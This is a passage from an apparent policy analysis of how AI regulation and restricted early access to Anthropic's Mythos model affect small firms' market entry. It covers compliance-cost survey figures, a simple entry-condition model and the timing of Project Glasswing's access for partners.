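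Surveys of smaller firms give higher figures for the burden of regulation. TechRound cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, the trade association for small technology firms, in which 58% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays because of regulation. Average yearly losses from legal uncertainty were between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm. ACT campaigns for lighter rules, and its figures cover regulation in general. A software executive quoted by TechRound estimates that the use-based rules initially cost a small firm under €50,000 if it only uses a model through an API, and €200,000 to €500,000 if it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

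Researchers could isolate the effect of designation by using the gap between the EU's compute threshold and the American ones. Developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have upper-tier duties in the EU, but these models fall below the compute thresholds in California and New York. Researchers could check whether small developers withhold such models from the EU more often than models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If they do, and large developers don't, the cost of designation would be a likely reason. There will be few cases for some years, so researchers would also have to interview the developers.

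### Early access for chosen partners

Restricted access can concentrate a market even if nobody pays any compliance costs. Janßen and colleagues' framework helps to separate the two effects. A firm enters if

r − Δ > C

where r is the revenue it would otherwise expect, Δ is the revenue it loses because of the rule or restriction, and C is its cost of entry. Compliance raises C. Being shut out of a model that competitors can use raises Δ.

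Suppose a security startup expects revenue of €3 million and costs of €2.6 million. It would still enter the market if paperwork added €100,000 to its costs. But if customers who would have paid it €500,000 choose a competitor with a more capable model, its revenue falls to €2.5 million. It then stays out, and it can't solve this by spending more on compliance.

Project Glasswing gave some security companies a head start over smaller competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's launch partners in April 2026, while most small security firms had to wait until October to apply for a Mythos model. The partners could use those six months to find flaws, improve their products and learn how to use the model. Any resulting concentration would be in the market for security services, so a count of model developers would not show it.

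Anthropic also sells its own product in that market, Claude Security. From August, its business customers could use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, two months before independent security firms in general could apply for the model. Anthropic had a safety reason for giving access in this order, but it may still have gained a commercial advantage over the firms waiting for access.

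Lighter legal duties would not have prevented this, because Anthropic restricted Mythos under its own policy. Small firms needed a chance to apply earlier. A developer that can review only a few applications at first could still reserve some places for firms that compete with its partners and publish the date when general applications will open.
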